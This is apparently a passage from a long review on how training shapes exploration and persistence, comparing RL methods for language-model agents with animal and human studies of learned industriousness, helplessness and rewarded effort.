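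Transfer to Mastermind was minimal, which is harder to explain if the model learned a general strategy for gathering information. The training data included eight other groups of tasks and Wordle, which has much the same structure as Mastermind. In both games the player makes a guess, learns how close it was, and chooses the next guess to narrow down the remaining possibilities. Either what the model learned was not abstract enough to cover both games, or the model lacked some skill that Mastermind demands.

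The trained model also needed fewer turns. Better questions explain this more readily than greater curiosity does. In a game of twenty questions with 1,000 equally likely answers, a question that splits the remaining possibilities in half provides one bit of information, so about 10 such questions are enough. A question to which the answer is "yes" for only a tenth of the possibilities provides 0.47 bits on average, so a player who always asked such questions would need about 21. Both players may be equally inclined to ask, but the first asks about half as many questions because each rules out more possibilities on average.

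The training also selected for speed, since the preferred attempt was always the fastest success. It could therefore have taught the model to explore less in games where it had been asking more questions than it needed to. Despite the title *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Paprika is only weak evidence of a stronger tendency to explore, though it is good evidence that some skill at gathering information can carry over to new tasks.

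### Reward across several attempts

Paprika's data consisted of separate attempts. LaMer (Jiang and colleagues, December 2025) instead lets a model try the same task up to three times and gives earlier attempts credit for later success. This applies the meta-RL objective to language models. After each failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which it can read during the next attempt. An action's credit includes the reward from its own attempt, plus 0.6 times the reward from the next attempt and 0.36 times the reward from the one after that, so a failed attempt still earns credit if a later one succeeds.

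A hypothetical example shows why this makes early exploration worthwhile. Suppose a model can go straight for the goal, with a 40% chance of success on each attempt. Or it can spend most of the first attempt looking around, which lowers its chance of success to 20% on that attempt but raises it to 90% on the next two. Training on single attempts favours going straight for the goal. With three attempts and a discount of 0.6, going straight for the goal has an expected return of 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.36 × 0.144, or about 0.60, where 0.24 and 0.144 are the chances of first succeeding on the second and third attempts. Looking around first has an expected return of about 0.66. With a discount of 0.3, going straight for the goal is better, at 0.48 against 0.42. A designer can therefore change how strongly training favours exploration by changing the discount. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments,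 the best discount was higher for Minesweeper than for the other games they compared.

The table compares LaMer with the strongest of several ordinary RL methods by the percentage of tasks solved within one attempt and within three. Both methods used a 4-billion-parameter model and the same number of attempts in training.

| Method | Sokoban | Minesweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL, one attempt | 41.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
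| LaMer, one attempt | 42.4 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| Ordinary RL, three attempts | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| LaMer, three attempts | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as one would expect of a model that gives up some immediate success for information. In Sokoban, the player can see the whole puzzle from the start, so there is nothing hidden to discover, and LaMer's result more likely comes from learning to use its mistakes. When the model could see its past moves but not its reflections, it solved 34.8% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts, fewer than ordinary RL did. With only the reflections, it solved 56.4%.

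LaMer kept its advantage over ordinary RL on harder versions of the games. It led by about 10 percentage points with the most boxes in Sokoban and by about 5 with the most mines in Minesweeper. Jiang and colleagues also trained models on four kinds of household chore in AlfWorld and tested them on two others. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary RL, and on 50.2% of those that involved placing two objects, compared with 36.0%. But cooling an object is not very different from heating one, which was among the trained chores. Jiang and colleagues describe the transfer as reaching harder environments of the same kind or fairly similar ones.

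They also measured how varied the models' attempts were. The original model's attempts varied most but seldom succeeded. Ordinary RL reduced the variety sharply, and LaMer kept more of it than ordinary RL did.

### When outcome rewards narrow exploration

Ordinary RL rewards whatever worked, so it can make a model more successful while leaving it with fewer approaches to try. Suppose a model solves problem A 50% of the time and problem B 5% of the time. After training, it solves A 95% of the time but never solves B, so its average success on a single attempt rises from 27.5% to 47.5%. But given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve A and have a 96% chance of solving B, while the trained model would solve only A.

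Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, found this pattern with GRPO. The trained model was more likely than the original to solve a problem in a few attempts, but its advantage shrank with more attempts and could become a disadvantage. They prevented this loss by rewarding novelty. A language model's internal activity while it writes an answer can serve as a rough summary of the answer's content, so they gave a larger bonus to answers whose activity differed from that of the others in the group.

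If h is the list of numbers that summarises an answer, the bonus is proportional to

hᵀ (λI + Σ hⱼhⱼᵀ)⁻¹ h

where I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant and the sum runs over all the answers in the group. In a simplified case with λ = 1 and summaries of length 1, suppose seven of eight answers are identical and the eighth has nothing in common with them. The odd one out then gets a bonus of 1/2, and each of the others gets 1/8. On a set of hard competition problems (AIME 2024), a model trained with this bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256. This is novelty seeking, but the reward for correct answers keeps it tied to the task. It shows up as variety between attempts, which need not mean that the model gathers more information within one.

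Outcome rewards don't always narrow exploration. In the bandit experiments with recurrent networks, they taught a network to pull the lever that revealed where the best reward was, because the total reward included later pulls. Narrowing is more likely when the reward counts only one attempt, the model already has an approach that sometimes works, and training never requires it to find out anything new. GRPO also can't widen a model's range on a problem where every attempt fails, because all the attempts get zero credit.

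### Separate rewards for exploring

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured exploration separately from task success. They placed language-model agents in text environments with no task and told them to find out as much as they could in up to 100 steps. Each environment had a checklist of places, objects and possible interactions, and they scored an agent by the share it discovered.

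A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model covered 28.5% of the checklists on average, but only 18.8% after ordinary RL on tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 22.2% to 12.6%. Training for success seems to have made the agents explore less, though they may also have become worse at following unfamiliar instructions, like the fine-tuned models that ignored new rules in Sokoban. Claude Opus 4.5, which had none of this training, covered 89.5%, so poor exploration is not a general limitation of language models.

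Ye and colleagues then alternated between rewarding the agent for completing tasks and rewarding it for covering the checklist, using the checklist in about one round in six. At test time, the agent could either start on a task directly or explore first and write a summary to use during the task. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's average success rate across three environments: AlfWorld, TextCraft and a simulated science laboratory.

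| Training | Start directly | Explore first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Exploring only | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Tasks only | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Both | 77.2 | 79.5 |

An agent rewarded only for exploring became twice as good at the tasks. Much of this improvement may come from knowledge of how the environments work. The last two rows are more informative about exploration. Extra time to look around helped the agent trained on both exploration and tasks, but slightly hurt the one trained only on tasks.

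The agents also behaved differently when they started directly. In failed attempts, the agent trained only on tasks had a repeated-action rate of 63.4% and an error-recovery rate of 0%, compared with 24.9% and 20.1% for the agent trained on both. These figures come from different sets of failures, because the second agent failed less often, but that alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

The checklist reward favours broad coverage whether or not a task needs it, so it is closer to novelty seeking than to information gathering. But people had decided what belonged on the list, so an agent could not earn rewards by watching random noise. In the tasks, the agent did more than cover ground, since it looked for information more often and changed course after errors. The benefit also survived when Ye and colleagues moved objects in AlfWorld, added distractions and changed the conditions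 for some actions. The agent trained only on tasks did much worse in these altered versions. All of them were based on a familiar environment, however, so the experiment does not show whether the tendency would carry over to an entirely new kind of environment.

Exploring first does not always help. When agents had only 10 steps to explore, their summaries lowered another model's success rate, presumably because a little scattered information distracted the model more than it helped.

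### Learning to predict what the environment returns

Changes made before RL can also affect how much variety remains afterward. When developers fine-tune a model on records of an agent working on tasks, they normally train it to produce the agent's actions but not the environment's responses, because the finished agent won't have to write those. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, trained models on both, which requires no extra data. If the record shows a command followed by an error message, the model learns to predict the error as well as the command.

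They used 50,000 records of agents working in a computer terminal, then applied the same GRPO training to each model. The table shows the percentage of 89 unfamiliar terminal tasks that the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models solved in one attempt and within 16 attempts.

| Fine-tuning | 4B, one | 4B, sixteen | 8B, one | 8B, sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only, before RL | 4.5 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 24.7 |
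| Actions and responses, before RL | 4.4 | 18.0 | 7.9 | 22.5 |
| Actions only, after RL | 5.6 | 18.0 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| Actions and responses, after RL | 7.2 | 19.1 | 11.0 | 27.0 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on actions only, RL improved the score for single attempts but slightly lowered the score for 16 attempts. When fine-tuning had included the responses, RL improved both. After RL, this second model was a little less reliable on a single attempt than the actions-only model, but it solved 24 tasks at least once, compared with 21. The smaller model did better on both measures, though its lead at 16 attempts was within the margin of error. The error estimates cover only repeated attempts by the same models, so they don't measure how much the results would change if Zhang and colleagues repeated the training.

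The effect carried over to editing code in six programming languages, a task that appeared in neither the fine-tuning nor the RL data. After RL, the 4-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict responses solved 13.9% of these tasks in one attempt, compared with 9.7% for the other model. Before RL, it had done slightly worse than the other model. For the larger models, the gap after RL was 1.5 points.

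Zhang and colleagues trace the difference to the variety that remained after RL. The models varied about equally in how they began a command, but the one trained on responses varied more in the later parts, such as file paths and settings. In one task, it tried different launch settings for a virtual machine one at a time until it found a memory configuration that worked. When they raised the randomness of the actions-only model to match, its scores changed by at most 0.7 points and it solved no additional tasks. The useful variety was therefore more selective than added randomness, perhaps because a model that can predict what a command will do keeps varying the choices that might change the result.

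## How rewarded effort changes persistence in animals and people

Psychologists usually measure an animal's persistence by stopping its reward. If a rat has learned to run down an alley for food, they stop providing the food and see how long the rat keeps running. The decline in running is called extinction. A rat that found food on every run usually gives up sooner than one that found it on only half of them. This is the partial reinforcement extinction effect. It surprised early researchers because, according to the leading theory of the time, each reward strengthens the behaviour before it, so the rat with more rewards should have lasted longer.

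Part of the effect may come from the time it takes to notice that the food has stopped. If food turns up at random on half the runs, there is a 1 in 32 chance of five empty runs in a row even when nothing has changed. A rat that has always found food has good reason to stop after one or two. The rats would then differ in what they know about the alley, but not necessarily in how persistent they are in general. The two best-known theories propose that the rats have also learned to respond differently to failure.

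### Frustration and memory

In Abram Amsel's 1958 theory, a rat that has found food several times at the end of an alley comes to expect it, so an empty dish frustrates it. After a few empty dishes, the rat starts to feel some frustration in the alley before it reaches the dish, which at first disrupts its running. But a rat on partial reinforcement sometimes keeps running anyway and finds food. This reward strengthens running while frustrated, until frustration becomes one of the cues that make the rat run. When the food stops for good, this rat responds to frustration by running, a response that a rat that always found food had no chance to learn.

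In the 1960s, E. J. Capaldi explained the effect by memory. A rat that finds no food on one run still partly remembers this when it starts the next. If it then finds food, it learns to run when it remembers having just failed. The order of outcomes should therefore matter. Suppose two rats each make three runs a day, and the first finds food only on its third run while the second finds it only on its first. If the memory fades overnight, only the first rat ever finds food while remembering a failure. Capaldi's theory predicts that the first rat will be more persistent, although both have found food equally often.

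In *Learned Industriousness* (1992), Robert Eisenberger accepts that both processes contribute to the effect. But neither obviously predicts that persistence will transfer to a different behaviour, because both tie one particular response to frustration or to the memory of failure. If the rat is moved to a box with a lever and food stops there, its frustration should make it run rather than keep pressing the lever.

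The theories can account for persistence that carries over from one place to another. In 1965, Brown and Logan gave two groups of rats food on every run in a black alley. One group also ran in a white alley, where it found food only some of the time. When food stopped in the black alley, the group that had also run in the white alley ran faster than the other group. But the task in both alleys was to run, so the response the rats had learned in one also suited the other.

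### From the runway to the lever

Wenrich, Eckman, Moore and Houston tested transfer between two behaviours in 1967. They gave some rats food for every trip down a runway and others food for every 15th trip. They then taught all the rats to press a lever and rewarded every press. When they stopped the food, the rats that had made 15 trips per reward pressed the lever more than the others.

Every press had earned food for both groups in the earlier lever stage, so both should have noticed equally quickly when the lever stopped working. The difference between the groups must therefore have come from the runway.

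McCuller, Wong and Amsel found transfer in the other direction in 1976. Their rats first pressed a lever either 15 times or once for each food reward, then learned to run down an alley for food. After the food in the alley stopped, the rats that had pressed 15 times per reward ran faster than the others. Wong and Amsel reported that the difference remained after the rats had relearned to run for food and the food had stopped again.

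Amsel had by then broadened his theory. In 1972 he proposed that an animal that keeps working through a disturbance of any kind becomes less easily disturbed by similar ones, whatever it is doing. Wong suggested that rats learn a general strategy of trying when they expect frustration. These versions do predict transfer between behaviours, so they are alternatives to Eisenberger's explanation.

### Eisenberger's theory

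Eisenberger proposed that rewarded work changes how effort feels. The theory assumes that effort feels much the same whatever causes it, so that pressing a lever many times, pressing it hard and pressing it with a precise force all produce similar, though not identical, sensations. Eisenberger extends this to mental work such as difficult sums, while granting that the likeness between physical and mental effort may be partly metaphorical.

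Effort is normally unpleasant, and animals tend to choose the easier of two ways to get the same reward. But if food regularly follows hard work, animals come to associate the sensation of working hard with food, as they would a sound that regularly came before food. The sensation becomes a secondary reward, which means it gains value from the food it accompanies, and this offsets some of its unpleasantness. Rewards for easy work have the opposite effect, because they attach value to low effort. Since the value attaches to the sensation rather than to any one response, the change can affect every task that produces a similar sensation.

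A simplified calculation shows how this would change an animal's choices. Suppose a rat values a lever at the number of pellets it gives minus *c* times the effort it takes, where *c* measures how unpleasant the rat finds effort. A stiff lever takes 5 units of effort and gives two pellets, and a light one takes 1 unit and gives one pellet. If *c* is 0.3, the stiff lever is worth 0.5 and the light one 0.7, so the rat chooses the light one. If training lowers *c* to 0.2, the values become 1.0 and 0.8, and the rat switches to the stiff lever. But if both levers gave one pellet, the rat would choose the light one at either value of *c*. On this theory, an industrious animal still dislikes effort but accepts more of it for a better reward.

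The theory also predicts that the change will be greatest in situations that resemble the training, and that training on several different tasks will spread it further by linking rewarded effort to more kinds of situation. Because each form of effort feels slightly different, an animal rewarded for speed should later improve more in speed than in accuracy. These predictions depend on how effort feels, so they give no direct reason to expect the same in a language model.

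### Separating effort from failure

A rat that must press a lever 15 times for each pellet works harder than one that must press once, but it also makes 14 unrewarded presses. Either the effort or the unrewarded presses could explain its later persistence. To separate the two, Eisenberger, Carlson, Guile and Shapiro (1979) varied the force of the press, requiring some rats to press hard and others lightly. Rats that must press hard often press too weakly and get nothing, so the researchers paired each of them with a light-pressing rat to match the number of unrewarded presses. Whenever the first rat pressed too weakly, its partner had to make an extra press for its own food.

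All the rats had already learned to make round trips in a runway for food. When they returned to it and found no food, those that had pressed hard made trips at a substantially higher rate than those that had pressed lightly. Hard-pressing rats also made more trips in another experiment in which the runway still occasionally provided food. According to Eisenberger, the hard-pressing rats had not needed more presses or more time to earn their food, so the force itself seems to have mattered. This also counts against Howard Rachlin's suggestion that the animals learn a rule such as "keep going and food will come", because pressing hard does not teach a rat to keep going for longer.

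Eisenberger and Leonard used a similar design with college students in 1980. One group solved difficult anagrams, another solved easy ones, and a control group just read the answers. In a yoked group, each student was matched with a student from the difficult-anagram group, and received an easy anagram wherever that student had succeeded and an impossible one wherever that student had failed. The yoked students therefore had the same sequence of successes and failures, but didn't have to work hard for the successes. Everyone then worked on unsolvable visual problems, and the students who had solved difficult anagrams persisted longer than the comparison groups.

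However, the yoked students may have learned that effort is useless, because they succeeded only when the work was easy and failed whenever they tried hard. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from the yoked students becoming less persistent, rather than from the others becoming more persistent.

Persisting on an impossible problem wastes time, so tests that use one can't show whether training helps. Eisenberger, Weier, Masterson and Theis avoided this in 1989 by offering rats a choice between two pellets for pressing one lever hard and one pellet for pressing another lightly. Between two rounds of choices, some rats earned food in a runway for every fifth round trip and others for every trip. Two more groups got free food in the runway at the same intervals as the first two. Only the rats that had made five trips per reward began to choose the harder press more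 often, and they continued for all 12 test sessions. By then they had plenty of experience with both levers, so they are unlikely to have been mistaken about how many pellets each one gave.

The rats that got free food after long waits did not change their choices. This is hard to explain if persistence comes from getting used to any kind of frustration, since waiting should be frustrating too. In other experiments, making rats wait for food increased their willingness to wait for a larger reward, but making them work did not. Children showed the same pattern. Tolerance of delay and tolerance of effort therefore seem to be distinct, although people often call both self-control.

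### How far the tendency spreads

Eisenberger, Masterson and McDermitt tested the effect of varied training in 1982. Students trained on difficult anagrams, sums or visual problems, or on a mixture of all three. Each group had the same number of problems. The students then wrote a short essay. Those who had trained on the mixture wrote the longest essays, and also the best for their length.

How people describe their training seems to matter as well. In a 1990 experiment, Eisenberger paid children for remembering large numbers of pictures and taught some of them to credit their success to effort. One group learned to say that trying hard helped them remember pictures, and another to say, "When I try hard, I do well in all my school work." The children then chose between copying many nonsense words for a large reward and copying few for a small one. Those who had learned the broader statement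 chose the harder task more often than the other groups. It is unclear whether the statement helped a change in how effort felt carry over to the new task, or whether the children simply inferred from it what the adults wanted.

Other experiments showed limits to how far the effects of rewarded effort spread. Children rewarded for reading accurately went on to make more accurate drawings and stories, while those rewarded for reading fast wrote stories faster. Amsel's broader theory does not easily explain this, because the frustrations of working fast and working accurately would have to be quite different. In another study, two experimenters took turns giving students pairs of cartoons to compare. One always asked for five differences and the other for only one. When one of the two later asked for an essay, the students wrote longer and better essays for the more demanding experimenter.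 Part of what they had learned was when and for whom to work hard, so this result looks less like a general disposition than some of the others do.

The effect also appeared outside the laboratory. On a psychiatric ward, an attendant asked patients with depression to help with small chores and thanked some of them after each chore and others after every four or five. A psychologist later asked the patients to sort cards. Those who had done more chores for each word of thanks spent longer sorting, although the difference shrank over four sessions. Schoolchildren with learning disabilities earned a token either for every word they learned or for every four or five words. The children who had to learn more words for each token later spent more time working on a mathematics test. The aide who rated them did not know which group each child was in.

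Experimenters can also train persistence unintentionally. Some laboratories put rats' food on the cage floor, while others put it in a hopper, where rats must gnaw it through wire mesh. After 27 days, rats fed from the hopper persisted more than rats fed from the floor when a separate runway stopped providing food. There was no such difference after 9 days.

Eisenberger and Masterson found that students who had worked on difficult problems were less likely than others to claim falsely that they had solved nearly impossible anagrams. In a later study, such training made students with a weak work ethic hold out longer before cheating, but had no reliable effect on students with a strong one. Without training, students with a strong work ethic already held out almost twice as long as those with a weak one. One explanation is that people who mind effort less have less reason to take a dishonest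 shortcut.

These experiments cover an unusually wide range of tasks and include better controls than most early work on transfer. But many of them came from Eisenberger's laboratory, and *Learned Industriousness* usually reports which group did better but not by how much. Most of the experiments also predate the practice of registering hypotheses in advance, so unsuccessful ones may have gone unpublished.

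### Whether hard work makes its reward more valuable

Another possible explanation is that effort makes the reward more attractive. People sometimes justify hard work by deciding the result was worth it. If animals also came to value food more after working for it, they would work harder for food on any task, even if effort felt as unpleasant as before.

In *"Work Ethic" in Pigeons* (2000), Clement, Feltus and colleagues trained pigeons to peck a white key. Two colours then appeared, and pecking the correct one earned food. On some trials the white key took one peck and led to one pair of colours, such as red and yellow. On others it took 20 pecks and led to another pair, such as green and blue. The food was the same in both cases. When the pigeons later chose between the two correct colours, they picked the 20-peck colour 69.3% of the time.

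Thomas Zentall's *Animals Prefer Reinforcement that Follows Greater Effort* describes a similar result with starlings, which preferred a colour they had flown 16 cage lengths to reach over one they had flown 4 to reach. But Zentall, who took part in the pigeon study, doubts that pigeons justify their efforts to themselves. He attributes the preference to contrast. Twenty pecks leave the bird in a slightly worse state than one peck, so the signal for food that follows is a greater improvement. Pigeons also preferred colours that had followed a six-second delay (65.4%) or a missed feeding (66.7%), if a signal had warned them what was coming. If contrast explains all these results, effort has no special role in them.

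Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the original finding. In 2007, Vasconcelos, Urcuioli and Lionello-DeNolf gave pigeons 20 more practice sessions after they had learned the colours, and found no reliable preference. Zentall argues that the effect often needs up to 60 such sessions. Vasconcelos and Urcuioli then gave at least 60 in each of two experiments, one using the original procedure and the other a procedure like the one used with starlings. Neither experiment produced a significant preference (*Extensive Training is Insufficient to Produce the Work-Ethic Effect in Pigeons*, 2009).

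Small samples make the failures harder to interpret. Zentall points to one with only four pigeons, which chose the high-effort colour about 62% of the time, close to the original figure. Even if all four had preferred the same colour, a simple test counting the birds that preferred each colour would not have been significant, because four birds with no real preference would all agree one time in eight. The effect may be real but smaller or less reliable than it first appeared.

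Eisenberger's theory is that effort becomes less unpleasant, not that its reward becomes more valuable, so these failures don't directly contradict it. If hard work doesn't reliably make a reward more attractive, there is also less support for using that effect to explain the transfer experiments. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Mirsky, rats preferred a level alley to a sloping one, but after finding food in both, they showed no preference for the food compartment at the end of the slope.

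### Learned helplessness

In experiments on learned helplessness, animals stopped trying after their efforts had no effect, which seemed to be the opposite of industriousness. In 1967, Martin Seligman, Steven Maier and Bruce Overmier published experiments in which dogs received electric shocks they could not prevent. In Seligman and Maier's version, some dogs could stop each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Each was yoked to a partner that received shocks of the same length but could not stop them. A third group received no shocks at this stage.

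A day later, every dog went into a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Most dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks learned to escape, as did most dogs that had received none. Three-quarters of the yoked dogs failed on at least nine of ten trials, and many of them lay still until the shock ended. The two shocked groups had received the same amount of shock, so the difference had to come from whether they could control it. Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered and still expected this in the new box.

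In 2016, after decades of research on rats' brains, Maier and Seligman reversed their earlier explanation. They concluded that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that animals learn that they have control. Prolonged shock activates neurons in the brainstem's dorsal raphe nucleus, whose output suppresses attempts to escape. This requires no learning. If the animal can stop the shock, circuits in the prefrontal cortex detect that it has control and quieten those neurons. When researchers blocked this part of the cortex, rats that could stop the shocks later became as passive as rats that could not. When they activated it during shocks that the rats could not stop, the rats did not become passive.

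The revision helps explain why, in the early experiments, animals that could stop the shocks did no better afterwards than animals that had received none. Control may have taught them something that the tests were too easy to reveal. Volpicelli and colleagues tested this with rats in 1983 and found that earlier control over shocks helped on a task that rats learn slowly, but not on one they learn quickly.

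Being able to stop shocks also makes animals less affected by later shocks they cannot stop. Eisenberger reports that effort adds to this protection. Rats that had made five runway trips for each pellet later pressed a lever for food more persistently, despite occasional unavoidable shocks, than rats that had received a pellet for each trip.

Learning that one's actions have an effect cannot by itself explain Eisenberger's results on industriousness. The rats that got food for every runway trip controlled their rewards just as fully as those that had to make five trips, but only the second group became more willing to press hard.

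### Paying people for effort

In most of these experiments, people earned rewards by succeeding at hard tasks, so they might have learned to like succeeding, or to feel confident, without coming to mind effort less. Clay, Mlynski and colleagues tried to reward effort itself in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (2022). They had 121 students watch a series of letters and say whether each matched the one shown one, two or three places earlier. They set the payments using the time between the heart's electrical signal and the moment it begins to pump blood, which gets shorter when a person works harder. A control group received random payments.

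The students then moved on to addition problems and chose their difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5. They knew they would get no more rewards and no feedback. Those whose pay had depended on effort chose an average difficulty of 3.10, compared with 2.87 in the control group. The difference was statistically significant after adjusting for how good the students thought they were at mathematics, but narrowly missed significance without the adjustment.

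Most of the variation in the students' pay came from the difficulty of the task rather than from their heart measurements. A block of the easiest task paid 1 to 5 cents and a block of the hardest paid 40 to 60, and the heart measurements only changed the payment within these ranges. Clay and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have learned to associate money with demanding tasks, and that this could have briefly biased their choices.

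They repeated the experiment online five times with 1,457 people in all, paying for difficulty alone. Two of the five gave significant results on their own, and all five combined showed an effect of 0.22 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.33). If choices follow a normal distribution, a random person from the trained group would choose harder problems than a random person from the control group about 56% of the time. The effect is small, but the training took only about 12 minutes. Accuracy at each level of difficulty was about the same in both groups, so people were not just choosing harder problems and then giving up.

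Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025), in *The pleasure of effort*, fixed the main weakness in the payments. They paid the effort group one cent for every 0.2 milliseconds the heart interval shortened, however hard the task was. Each person in the control group earned the same amounts as someone in the effort group, but in random order. All 194 participants then solved easy and hard sums without pay while electrodes recorded activity in the muscles used in smiling and frowning.

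The smiling muscle was more active in the effort group after people had finished a sum, especially a hard one. Within that group, it was also more active in people who said they had enjoyed the hard sums more. Because the response came after the work, it may reflect satisfaction at having made an effort more than enjoyment of the effort itself. The researchers had to exclude 11 people from the effort group but only 3 from the control group, mostly because of equipment problems and misunderstandings, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

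*An experimental manipulation of the value of effort* (2024) compared paying people for effort with paying them for performance. Kraus and colleagues describe its results as similar to those of Clay and colleagues but weaker. The comparison matters because pay and praise in schools and workplaces usually follow results. Clay and colleagues point out that people fail more often at hard tasks, so rewarding only success may teach them to associate effort with failure.

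All these studies measured the difficulty people chose or how they reacted to it, not how long they kept trying after a failure. They support Eisenberger's claim that effort can gain value, but they don't test the older finding about persistence. Audiffren, André and Baumeister (2022) reviewed 63 meta-analyses in *Training Willpower* and concluded that training improves performance on tasks that require self-control, flexible thinking or working memory. But such gains could come from greater skill without any change in disposition.

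### Physical training

Regular exercise would be a practical way to build industriousness if its effects spread to other kinds of work. In 1981, Boyagian and Nation rewarded students for pressing a pad either hard or lightly. A different experimenter in a different room then gave them anagrams, and those who had pressed hard solved them faster. The two tasks have little in common, and solving an anagram quickly is not the same as persisting with it.

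Laurence, Labuschagne and colleagues (2015), in *Regular Exercise Enhances Task-Based Industriousness in Laboratory Rats*, put eight rats in running balls for 20 minutes a day, five days a week, for seven weeks. Eight others spent the same time with a ball that did not move. In a maze with two food pellets on one side and six on the other, the exercised rats were more willing to climb a barrier to reach the six. They also worked longer at getting fruit out of a rubber toy. But the exercised rats had chosen the six pellets more often even before the researchers added the barrier. Exercise may therefore have made them better at learning where the food was, or more interested in it, without making effort less unpleasant.

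*An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value* (Stähler, Bieleke and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test in people, found that strenuous training did not increase how much people valued effort. The study assigned 34 young adults to strenuous jump training three times a week and 28 to their usual routine. Before and after the eight weeks, everyone rode an exercise bike, partly at fixed intensities and partly at intensities they chose. While riding, they rated how much they liked exerting themselves, from −5 to +5.

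During the free ride, the average rating went from 2.11 to 2.21 in the training group and from 1.21 to 1.13 in the control group. The analysis favoured, by a factor of 7.5, models in which training had no effect on these ratings. It also favoured no effect on how hard people chose to pedal, and recordings of brain activity during the fixed-intensity rides showed no effect. The training group had liked effort more from the start, so researchers who measured people only at the end could have mistaken this difference for an effect of training.

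Jumping and cycling are both physical, so this was an undemanding test of transfer. It also only partly tested Eisenberger's theory, because nobody received a reward for effort. Stähler and colleagues had expected the exercise to be rewarding in itself, for example by improving fitness. The participants did jump higher by the end, but their general fitness did not improve. Bernacer and colleagues had earlier found that a gentler three-month programme made inactive people less put off by effort, but they studied only decisions about exercise similar to the training.

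The trial was also fairly small, with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.36 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed one as small as the 0.22 that Clay and colleagues found for mental effort. Stähler and colleagues conclude that the evidence for transfer is weaker for physical effort than for mental effort, and that what people learn from physical training often applies only to the task and setting they trained in. They suggest that future trials reward people in proportion to their effort.

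## Persistence, switching and stubbornness in trained models

Training can make a language model more or less persistent, whether or not anything in the model resembles the feeling of effort in Eisenberger's theory. But several different behaviours can look like persistence. Suppose an agent has to save a report as a PDF and its usual export command fails. It may try another program, which is useful persistence. It may repeat the usual command because that command has nearly always worked, even after enough failures to suggest that something has changed. It may also repeat the command only because the command is already in its context, since language models tend to copy text from their context. Or, if the user then asks for a spreadsheet instead, the agent may keep making the PDF because everything else in its context suggests a PDF.

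An experimenter can tell these three kinds of agent apart by changing one thing at a time. An agent that weighs evidence will keep retrying a command for longer if that command often failed by chance in the past. An agent that copies earlier text will repeat the command less if the software describes the failure without quoting it. An agent that ignores its task will choose the same action whatever the task is.

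Researchers have begun to measure some of these behaviours separately. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tools, scores agents after an error on whether they respond to it, adjust their settings, switch to another approach, and avoid repeating exactly the same call. The score for avoiding repetition was only 35.7%. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a repeated call as a loop only if it returns the same result, so an agent can check a download several times as long as the answer changes. *TIDE* (2026) lets an agent return to where it started, since it may then take a new path, and counts only the actions that repeat the same loop.

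Exact repetition is common in failed runs. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts the steps at which an agent had already taken the same action in the same situation at least twice. These steps made up 48%, 88% and 77% of all steps in failed runs on three benchmarks. Such a step is a warning sign but doesn't prove that a run will fail, since 24 of the 159 runs that contained one succeeded.

### When to give up on a familiar action

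Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a text game in which they could calculate when a player should switch tools. Obstacles such as a locked chest block the exit from a room, and each obstacle has two tools beside it. The familiar tool for a chest is a key. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time, and the other tool, say a hammer, does nothing. In some games the rule has changed, and the key never works but the hammer does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so a player whose key has failed cannot tell bad luck from a changed rule.

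Let v be the chance that the rule has changed and k the number of times the key has failed. A working key fails k times in a row with probability 0.2^k, so the player should believe that the rule has changed with probability

belief = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k)

With v = 0.05, one failure raises the belief to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or 21%. A second failure raises it to 57% and a third to 87%.

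Suppose the player has only one more try. The hammer works with a probability equal to the player's belief that the rule has changed, and the key works with probability 0.8 × (1 − belief), so the hammer is better once the belief passes 44%. After one failure, the key has a 63% chance of working and the hammer has a 21% chance. After two, the chances are 35% for the key and 57% for the hammer. The best strategy is therefore to try the key twice and then switch. If rules change 30% of the time, a single failure raises the belief to 68%, and the player should switch at once.

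Trying the key a second time would count as a loop under DeLoop's definition, because the action and the result are both the same. But it is the right move here, and the player learns something from the second "nothing". If a working key opened the chest only half the time, the player should wait for four failures before switching, rather than two. Similarly, a rat used to partial reinforcement has reason to keep running for longer.

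The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games played by a scripted player, which switched after each failure with a probability equal to the belief. They then applied group-based RL, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. The table shows how often the models chose the hammer over the key.

| Chance that the rule has changed | Failures so far | Belief | Hammer before RL | Hammer after RL | Better choice |
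|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

Before RL, the models copied the scripted player almost perfectly. RL then moved them towards the better choice, whether that was staying with the key or switching, even though most rewarded games involved the key and might have been expected to make the models more stubborn. With the more reliable rules, they became more likely to stay with the key after one failure and less likely to after two. A researcher who measured retries after only the first or only the second failure would therefore have concluded that RL increased persistence or reduced it, depending on which they measured.

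The models stopped matching the belief because matching earns less reward. After two failures, a player who picks the hammer 57% of the time wins about 47% of last tries, while one who always picks it wins 57%. On new problems, RL closed 74% to 95% of the reward gap between the original models and the best possible player.

### Learning to switch everywhere or nowhere

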